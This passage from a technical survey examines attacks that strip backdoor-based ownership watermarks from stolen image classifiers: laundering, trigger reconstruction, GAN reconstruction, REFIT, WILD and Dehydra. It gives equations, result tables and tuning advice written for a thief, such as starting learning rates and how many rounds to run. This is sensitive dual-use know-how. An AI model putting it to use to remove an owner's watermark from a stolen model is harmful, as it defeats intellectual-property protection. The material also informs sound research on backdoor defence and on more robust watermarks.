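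The argument about the two older methods rests mostly on how they work. Aiken and colleagues compare laundering directly with Fine-Pruning only on malicious backdoors, and one of those comparisons is unfair. They report that laundering reduced the success rate of a speech backdoor to about 4.5%, against 13% for Fine-Pruning. But 13% is Liu and colleagues' figure for pruning alone, and adding fine-tuning lowered the rate to 2%.

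### Results with a few hundred images

Aiken and colleagues recreated the Zhang and Adi schemes and ran one round of laundering on each. The thief had 0.6% of the training data for the Zhang watermarks, which the paper counts as about 42 digits or 36 photographs per class. For the Adi watermark, the thief had 10.8%, or about 5,400 photographs. The Adi network was deeper, and resetting its early layers did too much damage, so the team reset only the second half.

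| Dataset and watermark | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Retention before | Retention after | Clean-model rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, content | 99.90% | 98.34% | 100% | 0.01% | 1.5% |
| MNIST, noise | 99.86% | 97.45% | 99.99% | 0.07% | 6% |
| MNIST, unrelated | 99.92% | 98.33% | 99.71% | 15% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, content | 90.24% | 87.65% | 100% | 1.4% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 89.01% | 84.14% | 100% | 0.5% | 4% |
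| CIFAR-10, unrelated | 89.77% | 85.34% | 99.94% | 16% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, Adi, added after training | 91.55% | 88.25% | 100% | 7% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, Adi, from the start | 91.85% | 84.73% | 100% | 7% | 12% |

The content and noise watermarks almost disappeared. Their retention fell below the clean-model rate, probably because the third step trains the network to give stamped images their true labels, and a clean model gets no such training.

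The unrelated-image watermark on CIFAR-10, for which the owner trained the network to classify handwritten 1s as airplanes, is harder to judge. Its 16% retention is above the 10% expected from guessing but far below 52%, the highest rate an unmarked network reached during training. In one example after laundering, the network classified the 1s as ships 52% of the time, airplanes 23% and trucks 21%. An unmarked network might well give similar answers, so these would be weak evidence of ownership.

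On CIFAR-10, removing the Zhang watermarks lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 percentage points. Aiken and colleagues consider this acceptable, because a thief with so few images usually couldn't do as well by training from scratch.

Zhang and colleagues' own removal test had made the content watermark look much safer. They deleted 90% of the network's parameters, and watermark retention was still 99.47%, while accuracy fell from 78.41% to 64.9%. The laundered networks started out more accurate, so the accuracy losses aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in retention is too large to be explained by starting accuracy.

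The Adi result is more surprising because the watermark's abstract images share no pattern, so the search has no single trigger to find. Yet retention fell to 7%, the same rate that Adi and colleagues had measured in an unwatermarked network. The rebuilt patterns may have contributed little, and general damage followed by retraining may have removed most of the watermark. This is plausible because Pang and colleagues removed malicious backdoors by resetting weights at random. Aiken and colleagues suspect that batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs, made the watermark fragile, and they reset it before retraining. They report no run in which they reset random neurons instead of the selected ones, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

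### How few images are too few

Aiken and colleagues repeated the attack with 10.8%, 6% and 0.6% of the training data, and then with a single image per class. They ran up to ten rounds each time.

One image per class was sometimes enough on MNIST, but it failed to remove the content watermark. On CIFAR-10 it was not enough to remove either the Zhang or the Adi watermarks. The three larger sets removed the Adi, content and noise watermarks, although accuracy fell more with each round when the set was smaller. Aiken and colleagues attributed this mainly to overfitting. On CIFAR-10, retention of the unrelated-image watermark rose and fell from one round to the next.

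Neural Network Laundering also tested a harder version of MNIST, with six letters added to the ten digits. The content watermark now disappeared even with one image per class. The unrelated-image watermark became harder to remove by the paper's standard, which requires retention below the rate at which a clean model picks the preset class. That rate drops when there are more classes, and it was difficult to get retention below it with either 0.6% of the data or one image per class.

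They advise thieves to stop after about three rounds, since more rounds reduce accuracy without removing much more of the watermark. A few rounds can help when there are several triggers. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all leading to the same class. A single search found and removed only one of them, but three rounds brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

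### Why a poor reconstruction can suffice

The pattern that laundering recovers from a content watermark doesn't look like the word the owner printed. Aiken and colleagues suggest that this matters little because the owner can't control exactly which features of the word the network learns. The thief only has to find a pattern close enough to those features to identify the neurons involved and overwrite them.

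The Neural Cleanse experiments support this explanation. In a digit classifier with a planted square of size 16, the search found a mask of size 12 in the right place. In a face recogniser with a different kind of backdoor, tuned to particular neurons, the planted trigger had size 3,481, but the search found one of size 311 elsewhere in the image. All the rebuilt triggers, including this one, had success rates above 97.5%.

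Wang and colleagues then tested how well a rebuilt trigger works for unlearning. They took a sample of the training data, usually 10%, stamped the rebuilt trigger on a fifth of it, kept the true labels and trained the network on the sample for one pass. For comparison, they repeated the training with the original trigger and with clean images only. The figures are attack success rates.

| Backdoored network | Before | Rebuilt trigger | True trigger | Clean images only |
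|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| Faces, YouTube | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0% | 95.10% |
| Faces, public figures | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Faces, neuron-tuned square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0% | 10.91% |
| Faces, neuron-tuned logo | 97.60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first four networks had backdoors planted in the usual way, by mislabelling training images. Retraining on clean images alone had almost no effect on these backdoors, but retraining with the rebuilt trigger removed them nearly as well as retraining with the true one. Owners embed watermarks in much the same way, so this is good evidence that a rough reconstruction of the trigger is enough to remove a watermark by retraining, at least when the trigger is a small patch.

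The rebuilt trigger is less reliable for choosing which neurons to delete. When Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons in one layer of the network with the neuron-tuned square, the rebuilt trigger's success rate dropped to 10.1%, but the true trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A thief who measured progress with the rebuilt trigger would have thought the watermark was nearly removed. Retraining the same network reduced the true trigger's success rate to 3.7%, which is a good reason for laundering to include both pruning and retraining.

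Aiken and colleagues conclude that watermarks should also have a property they call specificity, meaning that only training on images substantially similar to the owner's should remove the watermark. For example, if the owner's mark is a printed word, retraining on a blurry pattern that shares only some of its features should leave the watermark in place.

They don't offer a scheme that meets this requirement or specify what counts as "substantially similar". Such a scheme also wouldn't protect against model extraction, which doesn't involve rebuilding a trigger.

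### Rebuilding the trigger with a generator

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Detect and Remove Watermark in Deep Neural Networks via Generative Adversarial Networks*, use a second neural network to find the trigger. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce altered images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. In the preprint, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2021) give the details. The generator takes a clean image $x$ and produces a change $G(x)$ to add to it. For a candidate class $t$, training minimises a weighted sum of

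$$L_{\text{wm}} = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} f(x + G(x))_i - f(x + G(x))_t,\; 0\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad L_{\text{pert}} = \lVert G(x) \rVert_2.$$

The first quantity reaches zero when the watermarked model puts the altered image in class $t$, and the second keeps the change small. Here $t$ must be the class under test. The preprint defines it as the image's true class, but minimising the loss would then reward correct answers. As in Neural Cleanse, the attacker tries every class and looks for one needing an unusually small change. Across eight watermarked networks, the preset class needed a change of size 7 to 8, while every other class needed more than 11.

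The attacker then stamps the smallest pattern onto clean images, labels them correctly and fine-tunes the model on them. With 10% of the training data, this reduced retention of a "TEST" watermark from 99.99% to 1.2% on MNIST and to 1.4% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 0.77 percentage points on MNIST and 2.67 on CIFAR-10. The rebuilt patterns on CIFAR-10 barely resembled the real ones, though they were in roughly the right place.

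Those retention figures are about as low as the 1.4% that laundering reached against the content watermark on CIFAR-10, but the GAN attack used far more data. When limited to 1,000 images, or 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, it left retention at 8.3% and cut accuracy from 86% to 68%. Laundering kept accuracy at 87.65% with about 360 images. The two attacks used different networks, so the comparison is rough. Laundering probably did better partly because it also retrains on clean images, whereas the GAN attack fine-tunes only on stamped ones.

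The GAN tests covered only a white square and the word "TEST", both in the lower right corner. Triggers like these are the easiest to rebuild. Wang, Xue and colleagues see an advantage in letting the attacker check for a watermark first and leave an unmarked model alone. But a trigger set of abstract images may not make any class unusually easy to reach, so the attacker could mistake a watermarked model for a clean one. The attacker also can't rebuild some triggers that work on any image. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues found that existing reconstruction methods assume a fixed pattern of pixels and fail to detect backdoors triggered by a change in an image's style.

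## Removal by fine-tuning on a small labelled set: REFIT and WILD

Rebuilding a trigger works best when the trigger is a small pattern. A thief who has some labelled images can instead train the stolen model further to try to remove the watermark. Two attacks do this. *REFIT*, by Chen and colleagues, uses a much higher learning rate than earlier fine-tuning tests. WILD, which Liu, Li and colleagues presented in *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*, changes the images used for fine-tuning.

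Adi and colleagues' watermark survived fine-tuning on as many images as the owner had used. It was reasonable to expect the model to forget the watermark, because a network that learns a new task usually gets worse at its old ones (catastrophic forgetting), and the thief's images contain no triggers to reinforce the watermark.

### Why gentle fine-tuning leaves the watermark in place

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, changes the weights at step $t$ by the learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient $g_t$ of the loss on the current images. After $k$ steps, the weights have therefore moved by at most

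$$\lVert \theta_k - \theta_0 \rVert \le \eta \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \lVert g_t \rVert.$$

Both factors are small in a gentle attack. The stolen model already classifies most of the thief's images correctly, so the gradients are small, and Adi and colleagues set the rate to 0.001. The watermark also has some slack. In Chen and colleagues' replications, the models gave the preset labels with a confidence above 0.85, so a slight change in the weights wouldn't alter the answers. (How far the weights move also affects whether a watermark can come back.)

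Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by embedding the Adi watermark in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models and fine-tuning all the layers. They started at a learning rate of 0.00001 and doubled it every 20 passes through the data. Watermark retention barely changed until the rate reached about 0.001, after well over a hundred passes. The drop became noticeable around 0.005, and getting retention low enough required a still higher rate. The learning rate therefore mattered much more than the length of training.

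At the higher learning rates, each doubling first lowered accuracy on ordinary images, which then recovered over the next 20 passes, while watermark retention kept falling. A high rate thus seems to damage the whole network, after which the training data restore accuracy only on the main task. The weight penalty in Shafieinejad and colleagues' white-box attack and the random resets in Pang and colleagues' defence seem to work the same way.

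The learning rate at which fine-tuning starts to damage a watermark varies. Ngo and colleagues saw watermark retention fluctuate considerably even at 0.0001, although much of the loss at that rate was reversible.

Fine-tuning only the last part of the network is weaker still. Chen and colleagues found, as Adi and colleagues had, that updating only the output layer doesn't remove the watermark. Some recent robustness tests use much the same restriction. *X-Mark* (2026), which proposes a watermark for medical image datasets, describes fine-tuning only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, with 10% of the clean images and up to 100 passes. Watermark retention barely changed. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a thief with the weights would update the whole network.

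### Choosing a rate without seeing the triggers

REFIT starts at a learning rate of about 0.05, fifty times the one Adi and colleagues used for fine-tuning. On the CIFAR datasets, the rate then falls by 10% every 500 steps. Over 20 passes through the full CIFAR-10 training set, it would fall to about 0.006. The high initial rate removes the watermark, and the lower rates that follow let the model converge.

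A thief can't measure watermark retention, so Chen and colleagues suggest using accuracy to choose the starting learning rate. The rate should be high enough to cause a considerable drop in accuracy within the first few steps, which indicates that the weights have moved far enough. It shouldn't be so high that the fine-tuned model ends up little better than one trained from scratch. If in doubt, the thief can assume the watermark is strong and choose a higher rate.

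The rule is sensible, but the published results don't test it on its own. Chen and colleagues report the best settings for each watermark and dataset, and they could check watermark retention while choosing them. The best starting learning rates ranged from 0.003 to 0.15, though they say 0.05 worked relatively well in every case. A thief who guessed the rate would therefore probably lose some accuracy but still remove most of the watermarks they tested.

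The rule also depends on the watermark degrading before main-task accuracy does. *SEW* (2026) describes a newer watermark designed for specificity, the property that Aiken and colleagues had called for. High learning rates reduced its retention only after clean accuracy had fallen to an unacceptable level.

### Holding on to the weights that the main task needs

With 20% of the CIFAR-100 training set, the high rate alone cost about five percentage points of accuracy. The model was forgetting part of its main task along with the watermark. REFIT's first remedy is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which other researchers had developed so that a network could learn a new task without forgetting an old one. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

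$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EWC}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{basic}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the thief's labelled images. In the second, $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ in the stolen model, so the term grows as the weight moves away from that value. The number $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and $F_i$ sets its strength for each weight:

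$$F_i = \text{average of } s_i(x,y)^2, \qquad s_i(x,y) = \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;\text{ at } \theta = \theta^*.$$

Here $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $y$ for image $x$. The average is over the images in a dataset $D$, with each class $y$ drawn at random from the stolen model's probabilities. The values $F_i$ form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. $F_i$ is large if a small change in weight $i$ would strongly affect the model's answers on the images in $D$. In the original method, $D$ is the training data for the old task, but a thief doesn't have the owner's data and uses their own images instead. Since those images contain no triggers, a weight that matters only for the watermark gets an $F_i$ near zero, and fine-tuning can change it freely. Shafieinejad and colleagues' penalty pulls all weights towards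 zero alike, whereas EWC pulls the useful ones back towards their values in the stolen model.

EWC also protects weights that serve both the main task and the watermark, so it can help remove the watermark only if enough of the watermark depends on weights that ordinary images hardly use.

A strong penalty is also hard to combine with a high learning rate. In each step, the penalty alone multiplies a weight's distance from its stolen value by $1 - \eta\lambda F_i$. If $\eta\lambda F_i$ exceeds 1, the weight overshoots, and if it exceeds 2, the distance grows with every step. Chen and colleagues therefore scale the largest $F_i$ to 1 and cap all of them at $1/(\lambda\eta)$. Against the "TEST" watermark on CIFAR-10, they used $\lambda = 150$ and a starting rate of 0.03, which gives a cap of about 0.22. At that rate, the penalty returns every weight at the cap to its stolen value in one step.

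Estimating $F_i$ doesn't take much data. A sample of 100 images was enough to raise accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about one percentage point over basic fine-tuning, though the main experiments used 10,000 draws with replacement.

### Borrowing more images

REFIT's second remedy is to add unlabelled images and label them with the stolen model. For the CIFAR models, these images came from STL-10, which has 100,000 unlabelled photographs, or from ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Many of the images show things outside the model's classes, so their labels can be meaningless, but training on them still helps the fine-tuned model keep behaving like the original on a wide range of pictures.

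Chen and colleagues used only the model's top class as the label. Training on its class probabilities instead brought no improvement, and training on the raw scores behind those probabilities tended to leave more of the watermark. Pang and colleagues got better accuracy with full probabilities when their images came from another dataset. The thief may have to choose between a more accurate copy and one that retains less of the watermark.

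### What removal cost in accuracy

Chen and colleagues counted a watermark as removed when retention fell to a threshold set using ten unmarked models. For the two kinds of trigger below, the threshold was 20% on CIFAR-10, 10% on CIFAR-100 and 3% on ImageNet32. All the REFIT models met it, so the results list only clean accuracy, and an owner can't tell whether a CIFAR-10 model's retention was 19% or almost zero.

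The table shows the smallest labelled sets used on each dataset. The abstract images are from the Adi scheme. The last column uses STL-10 images for the CIFAR models and images from other classes for ImageNet32.

| Labelled data and trigger | Watermarked model | Trained from scratch | Basic REFIT | With EWC | With unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20%, "TEST" | 93.23% | 87.40% | 92.12% | 92.90% | 92.80% |
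| CIFAR-10, 20%, abstract | 93.63% | 87.40% | 91.19% | 91.85% | 92.41% |
| CIFAR-100, 20%, "TEST" | 73.83% | 56.72% | 68.88% | 71.80% | 71.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 20%, abstract | 73.37% | 56.72% | 68.55% | 69.91% | 71.02% |
| ImageNet32, 10%, "TEST" | 60.26% | 36.06% | 51.05% | 53.59% | 55.98% |
| ImageNet32, 10%, abstract | 60.04% | 36.06% | 50.76% | 52.02% | 53.87% |

Every version of REFIT did better than training from scratch on the same labelled images, so removal is worthwhile under the data bound. The gain was about five percentage points on CIFAR-10 and up to twenty on ImageNet32. Combining both remedies on ImageNet32 raised accuracy to 56.81% for "TEST" and 55.16% for abstract images, still several points below the stolen model's accuracy. With half of the labelled data, the combination came within one point of that accuracy.

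On CIFAR-10, starting from the stolen weights added little accuracy. A network trained from scratch on the same labelled images, plus STL-10 images labelled by the Adi-watermarked model, reached 91.15%, only 1.3 points below REFIT with the same data. In the same comparison on ImageNet32, the network trained from scratch reached 39.32% and REFIT reached 53.87%. Starting from the stolen weights therefore matters far more when the task is hard and labels are scarce.

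Chen and colleagues also ran REFIT without labelled images. Accuracy stayed within 1% of the stolen model's for two of the four watermarks on CIFAR-10 but for none on CIFAR-100, where the smallest loss was about 1.5 points, although they write that it could be within 1% on both datasets. Removing the Adi watermark this way reduced accuracy the most, by more than three points on CIFAR-10 and more than six on CIFAR-100.

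Pruning the model before fine-tuning made little difference. Chen and colleagues deleted 98.4% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of an Adi-watermarked CIFAR-10 model, and watermark retention was still 65%. After they fine-tuned the pruned model with REFIT's learning rates on 20% of the data, it reached 91.10% accuracy, compared with 90.82% without pruning. Much of fine-pruning's success may therefore come from the fine-tuning, at least against this kind of watermark.

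### WILD: erasing parts of the picture

WILD assumes that a trigger acts by covering part of an image. For example, a word printed over part of a photograph of a car makes the backdoored model classify it as an airplane, even though the car is still recognisable. Random erasing, a common way to vary training images, similarly overwrites a randomly placed rectangle. A thief who doesn't know the trigger can therefore erase random patches and train the model to ignore them.

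Liu, Li and colleagues combine two aims in one loss:

$$L = L_{\text{aug}} + \beta D.$$

$L_{\text{aug}}$ is the classification loss on the augmented images, which keep their true labels. $D$ measures the distance between the features of the clean images and those of the erased ones. Features are the numbers the network computes internally before it outputs a class. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of this distance. The researchers tried three measures for $D$.

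If the features $h(x)$ of a clean image are identical to the features $h(x')$ of its erased copy, the rest of the network has to give both images the same class, so covering that part of the picture can no longer change the answer. This would also disable a printed trigger word if the network treats the word like the patches it has learned to ignore. It might not, because the owner trained it to respond to that particular word.

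The strictness of this requirement depends on $D$. Some distances compare each image's features with those of its erased copy, while others compare the two sets of features as a whole. The latter are less strict because the two sets can be very similar even if a few images have moved to the wrong class.

### When two of three variants fail

WILD is claimed to remove watermarks using a small part of the training data, for all the typical kinds of trigger. Liu, Li and colleagues compared it with REFIT using 10%, 20% and 40% of the training data. The results with 10% included an exception to the claim. For content triggers on CIFAR-10, one variant of WILD left watermark retention at 2.78%, but the other two left it at 47.94% and 97.42%. The variants differ only in how they measure $D$. A thief has no triggers to test them with, and could easily pick the one that leaves the watermark almost intact.

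REFIT reduced retention to 1.71% in the same test, slightly lower than the best variant of WILD. However, its figures vary erratically across the three budgets, and some of those for 10% look inconsistent with those for 20% and 40%. The REFIT and WILD figures may have been swapped in the table. If so, WILD did better than it appears and REFIT did worse.

Wang, Xue and colleagues later used the published figures as a benchmark for their GAN attack. They listed 1.71% for REFIT, 2.78% for WILD and 1.4% for their own method, and judged the three attacks about equally good. That comparison omits the two variants that had failed. On MNIST, the figures were 3.27% for REFIT, 0.92% for WILD and 1.2% for the GAN attack.

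There is a further problem with treating this as a contest between the two methods. Liu, Li and colleagues ran REFIT with a different optimizer, RMSProp, at rates of 0.001 to 0.005. Chen and colleagues had used SGD at about 0.05. Under SGD, weight $i$ moves by $\eta g_i$ in each step. RMSProp divides this by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{g_i}{\sqrt{v_i}}, \qquad v_i \approx \text{recent average of } g_i^2.$$

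A weight therefore moves by roughly $\eta$ per step, however small its gradient. If the gradient is steady at 0.001, SGD at a rate of 0.05 moves the weight by 0.00005, while RMSProp at 0.001 moves it by about 0.001, twenty times as far. REFIT depends on a well-chosen learning rate and EWC penalty, and Chen and colleagues had tuned both for SGD. The switch to RMSProp might therefore explain the erratic figures. This makes the WILD paper better evidence about how WILD's own variants compare than about whether WILD or REFIT is stronger.

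### Why erasing doesn't imitate an unrelated image

WILD's loss makes the network treat partly covered photographs like whole ones. If the trigger is a patch on a photograph of a car, most of the car is still visible, so the model has a correct label to return to. Some watermarks instead use unrelated images as triggers, which laundering had to allow for. These images have no correct label, and random erasing never produces anything like them, so WILD's loss doesn't directly affect their features.

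Any loss of retention on unrelated images must therefore be a side effect. The two kinds of trigger may share some weights, or the fine-tuning may change the network enough to disturb the watermark, as in REFIT. Noise triggers are an intermediate case because they change the whole picture instead of one rectangle but keep the original object and its correct label.

REFIT avoids the problem by making no assumption about what the trigger looks like, and its tests on abstract images are direct evidence that this can work. But without such an assumption, REFIT has to disturb the whole network, which helps to explain why it loses so much accuracy on harder tasks.

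### How limited are 5,000 labelled images?

Both attacks are meant for a thief with limited data, but 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set is still 5,000 labelled images, or 500 per class, and the 20% that Chen and colleagues used is 10,000. For ImageNet32, 10% of the data for the 500 classes in their model is about 64,000 images. Aiken and colleagues removed content and noise watermarks from CIFAR-10 models with far fewer images, about 360.

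The thief's images were also unusually suitable because Chen and colleagues took them from the owner's own training set. They point out that a real thief could use other images of the same kind, but those images would still need correct labels and the same set of classes.

REFIT's transfer-learning experiments are closer to what a small company might do. The thief takes a watermarked model trained on ImageNet32 and adapts it to STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled images in ten classes. Without watermark removal, the adapted models reached about 92% to 93% accuracy. Basic REFIT lowered the "TEST" model's accuracy to 88.89%, and adding both remedies raised it to 93.31%. Training from scratch on the same 5,000 images gave only 66.15%, but a free model trained on ImageNet would probably have done about as well as the stolen one.

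### How fine-tuning fared against eleven schemes

Lee and colleagues ran a broader comparison of eleven schemes on five datasets. For CIFAR-10, the attacker had half of the test set, again 5,000 labelled images. The attacker added CIFAR-100 pictures labelled by the stolen model and fine-tuned for ten passes, using Adam with a fixed learning rate of 0.0005. Adam rescales gradients much as RMSProp does.

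They also tested an adaptive version for their stronger attacker, who knows how the owner makes triggers. This attacker trains an autoencoder, a network that outputs an altered copy of its input, to produce images that look like triggers and that the stolen model assigns to a chosen class. The attacker then gives these images other labels at random and adds them to the fine-tuning data.

The table shows retention on CIFAR-10 for six of the schemes. Pruning here means deleting the smallest parameters.

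| Trigger | Fine-tuning | Adaptive fine-tuning | Extraction | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 24.54% | 26.92% | 2.04% | 100% |
| Noise | 99.14% | 3.78% | 3.60% | 100% |
| Unrelated images, one label | 99.10% | 17.26% | 95.26% | 100% |
| Abstract images, random labels | 60% | 54% | 24% | 100% |
| Slightly perturbed images | 24% | 12% | 8% | 100% |
| Ordinary images, wrong labels | 1% | 2% | 2% | 100% |

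Whether fine-tuning removes a watermark depends heavily on how much retention the owner needs. Ordinary fine-tuning brought retention below 80% in 36 of the 55 combinations of scheme and dataset, but below 10% in only 19, counting only models that lost no more than 5% accuracy. At 60% retention, the abstract-image watermark would fail the near-perfect match that Adi and colleagues' verification requires, but an unmarked model would be unlikely to match so many random labels.

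Lee and colleagues did not test REFIT, but they recommend that future studies do. Their results therefore don't contradict REFIT's success against abstract images, which was achieved with a different optimizer and a tuned schedule. In both studies, harder tasks protected the watermark indirectly. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes, several attacks removed the watermark but reduced accuracy too much to count as successful.

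The triggers in the last row of the table are ordinary training images with wrong labels, so fine-tuning on other ordinary images also teaches the model the triggers' correct labels. Lee and colleagues advise owners to take triggers from the ordinary data because a thief then has trouble recognising and blocking the owner's queries, but this also makes the watermark very easy to remove by fine-tuning.

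They also recommend giving every trigger the same label, because the noise and unrelated-image schemes do so and held up best against ordinary fine-tuning. The shared label can't be the whole reason, since the content watermark in Zhang and colleagues' scheme also uses one label and kept only 24.54%. Lee and colleagues' other explanation seems more convincing. On CIFAR-10, the triggers of the two most robust schemes were farther from the model's decision boundaries than those of the two weakest, so the model had to change more before its answers to them changed.

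The results for unrelated images are hard to interpret. Even a freshly trained copy gave 95.26% of them the preset label, though extraction removed most of the other watermarks. Some of the CIFAR-100 pictures may have carried the watermark across, as Pang and colleagues suspected for their outside images. But a model may also put all images of one unfamiliar kind into the same class, whether or not it has a watermark. Aiken and colleagues saw an unmarked CIFAR-10 network give the preset label to 52% of such images. In Lee and colleagues' extraction tests, retention of this watermark was 100% on traffic signs and zero on CIFAR-100, as one would expect if the images tend to move between classes as a group.

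Adaptive fine-tuning then reduced retention of this most robust watermark from 99.10% to 17.26% on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs it initially failed, leaving retention at 99.77%. Lee and colleagues traced the failure to the extra images they had added to preserve accuracy. Without those images, retention fell to zero with no loss of accuracy.

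## Removal with almost no data: recovering watermark samples from the weights

REFIT and WILD need thousands of labelled images. In *MIRA*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe an attack for a thief who has about a thousand images or none. They later renamed the attack Dehydra and published it in *Neural Dehydration*. Like laundering, it searches the stolen model for substitutes for the owner's triggers. Laundering looks for a pattern that works on any photograph, while Dehydra generates whole images, so the triggers don't need to share a pattern.

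### Why the weights give the watermark away

Lu and colleagues argue that a large network's spare capacity, which lets it memorise its triggers, is also a weakness. Memorising the triggers leaves information about them in the weights, and a thief who has the weights can use this information to generate similar images.

Owners add to the risk when they try to make a watermark robust, because they train the network on each trigger much more often than on each ordinary image. In Adi and colleagues' scheme, for example, each trigger appeared several times in every pass through the data. Examples repeated during training may be easier to reconstruct.

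Molloy and colleagues judged their watermarks safe from this kind of reconstruction, called model inversion. Lu and colleagues object that the earlier test used a crude method and showed only that the resulting images looked meaningless. Such images might still activate many of the same neurons as the triggers, which could be enough for a thief to make the model unlearn the watermark.

### Inverting the model one class at a time

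The thief starts with a batch $B$ of 250 random images and a class $c$. The weights stay fixed while the thief adjusts the pixels to minimise

$$\sum_{\hat x \in B} \ell(\hat M(\hat x), c) + 0.01\,R_{\ell_2}(B) + 0.03\,R_{\text{tv}}(B) + 0.1\,R_{\text{bn}}(B).$$

The first term pushes the images into class $c$. $R_{\ell_2}$ penalises large pixel values, and $R_{\text{tv}}$ penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so both steer the images away from pure noise.

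$R_{\text{bn}}$ makes use of the network's batch normalization layers. Each of these layers stores the mean $\mu_l$ and variance $\sigma_l^2$ of the signals that reached it during training. If $\mu_l(B)$ and $\sigma_l^2(B)$ are the same quantities for the thief's batch, then

$$R_{\text{bn}}(B) = \sum_{l=1}^{L-2} \lVert \mu_l(B) - \mu_l \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \sigma_l^2(B) - \sigma_l^2 \rVert_2^2.$$

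The stored values summarise all the training data, including the triggers, which should have left a noticeable trace because the network saw them so often. The sum omits the last two of the $L$ layers because matching those would pull the images towards the average of all classes. Dehydra also removed several watermarks from a digit classifier that has no batch normalization, so the term isn't essential, at least on an easy task.

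The thief doesn't know the preset class and therefore repeats the search for every class. Each batch contains a single class, even though the stored values describe all of them, because a mixed batch could scatter traces of the watermark over images of every class. Images in a single-class batch pick up more of the watermark if that class is the preset one. The work grows with the number of classes, and a model with 100 classes requires 25,000 recovered images.

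### What the recovered images look like

Many of the recovered images share visible features with the triggers, though they aren't copies. Images from a model with an entangled watermark, whose triggers carry a square, contain white patches. Those from a model with the Adi watermark have colourful fringes that resemble its abstract trigger pictures. DeepInversion, an existing inversion method that mixes classes within a batch, gave more realistic pictures of the preset class, such as frogs, but they contained less of the watermark. The patterns that Neural Cleanse found were meaningless and looked much alike.

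Lu and colleagues then used each kind of image to unlearn three watermarks on CIFAR-10, keeping the rest of the attack the same. The table shows watermark retention after unlearning.

| Images used for unlearning | Content | Entangled | Adi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehydra | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| Neural Cleanse | 6% | 97% | 88% |
| DeepInversion | 44% | 98% | 13% |

Inverting one class at a time made a large difference for the content and entangled watermarks, which each have a single preset class, but almost none for the Adi watermark, whose labels are spread over all the classes.

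The 88% also supports the suspicion that laundering removed the Adi watermark mainly through general damage and retraining, since unlearning Neural Cleanse patterns has little effect on that watermark.

### Unlearning the recovered images

In the basic version of Dehydra, the thief fine-tunes the stolen model on two kinds of data:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y) \in X_{\text{aux}}} \ell(f_\theta(x), y) \; + \; 15 \sum_{\hat x} \text{KL}\big(f_\theta(\hat x), u\big).$$

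$X_{\text{aux}}$ contains whatever ordinary images the thief has, and the first sum preserves accuracy on them. The second sum covers the recovered images from every class. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's class probabilities are from $u$, which gives every class the same probability. Training therefore pushes the model's predictions on images that resemble triggers toward $u$.

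The basic version sharply reduced watermark retention but also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5 to 11 percentage points, even with 1,000 labelled images. Some recovered images were unrelated to the watermark, and others contained features that the main task needs. Lu and colleagues therefore added two refinements.

### Detecting a single preset class

Half of the schemes they tested give every trigger the same label. Against such a watermark, images recovered from the other classes are useless, and unlearning them only does damage. The thief can find the preset class by measuring how well the recovered images withstand random noise:

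$$\text{SmoothAcc}(B_c) = \frac{1}{|B_c|} \sum_{\hat x \in B_c} \Pr\big[f_{\theta + \epsilon_2}(\hat x + \epsilon_1) = c\big].$$

Here $\epsilon_1$ is Gaussian noise added to the image and $\epsilon_2$ is the same kind of noise added to the weights. During training, the preset class contains both its ordinary images and the triggers, so the network learns to assign a wider variety of inputs to it. The loss around that class should then be smoother, so small changes to the image or the weights are less likely to change the prediction.

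If the highest score exceeds the next highest by more than 0.4 on CIFAR-10, the thief keeps only the images from the top class. Otherwise, the thief assumes that the triggers have many labels and keeps all the images.

Lu and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier with two classes. The preset class tolerates more noise if the triggers are varied, differ from the class's ordinary images and appear often enough in training. The proof treats the triggers and ordinary images as a single Gaussian distribution, which is an approximation, so the experiments are better evidence. Lu and colleagues trained ten models for each scheme and dataset, and whenever the scheme had one preset class, that class scored highest.

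Mistaking one kind of watermark for the other can lower the model's accuracy or leave the watermark largely intact. When the researchers deliberately treated the content watermark as having many labels, the attack still removed it, but accuracy was 2.4 points lower. When they treated the Adi watermark as having a single label, 94% of its triggers still worked. They therefore set the threshold high.

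### Splitting the images, and working without data

Even the images recovered from the preset class are a mixture, because the batch normalization term pulls them towards the average of the training data, most of which is ordinary. Lu and colleagues found that the recovered images were usually closer to the class's ordinary images than to the triggers, so unlearning all of them would damage the model's ability to recognize the class.

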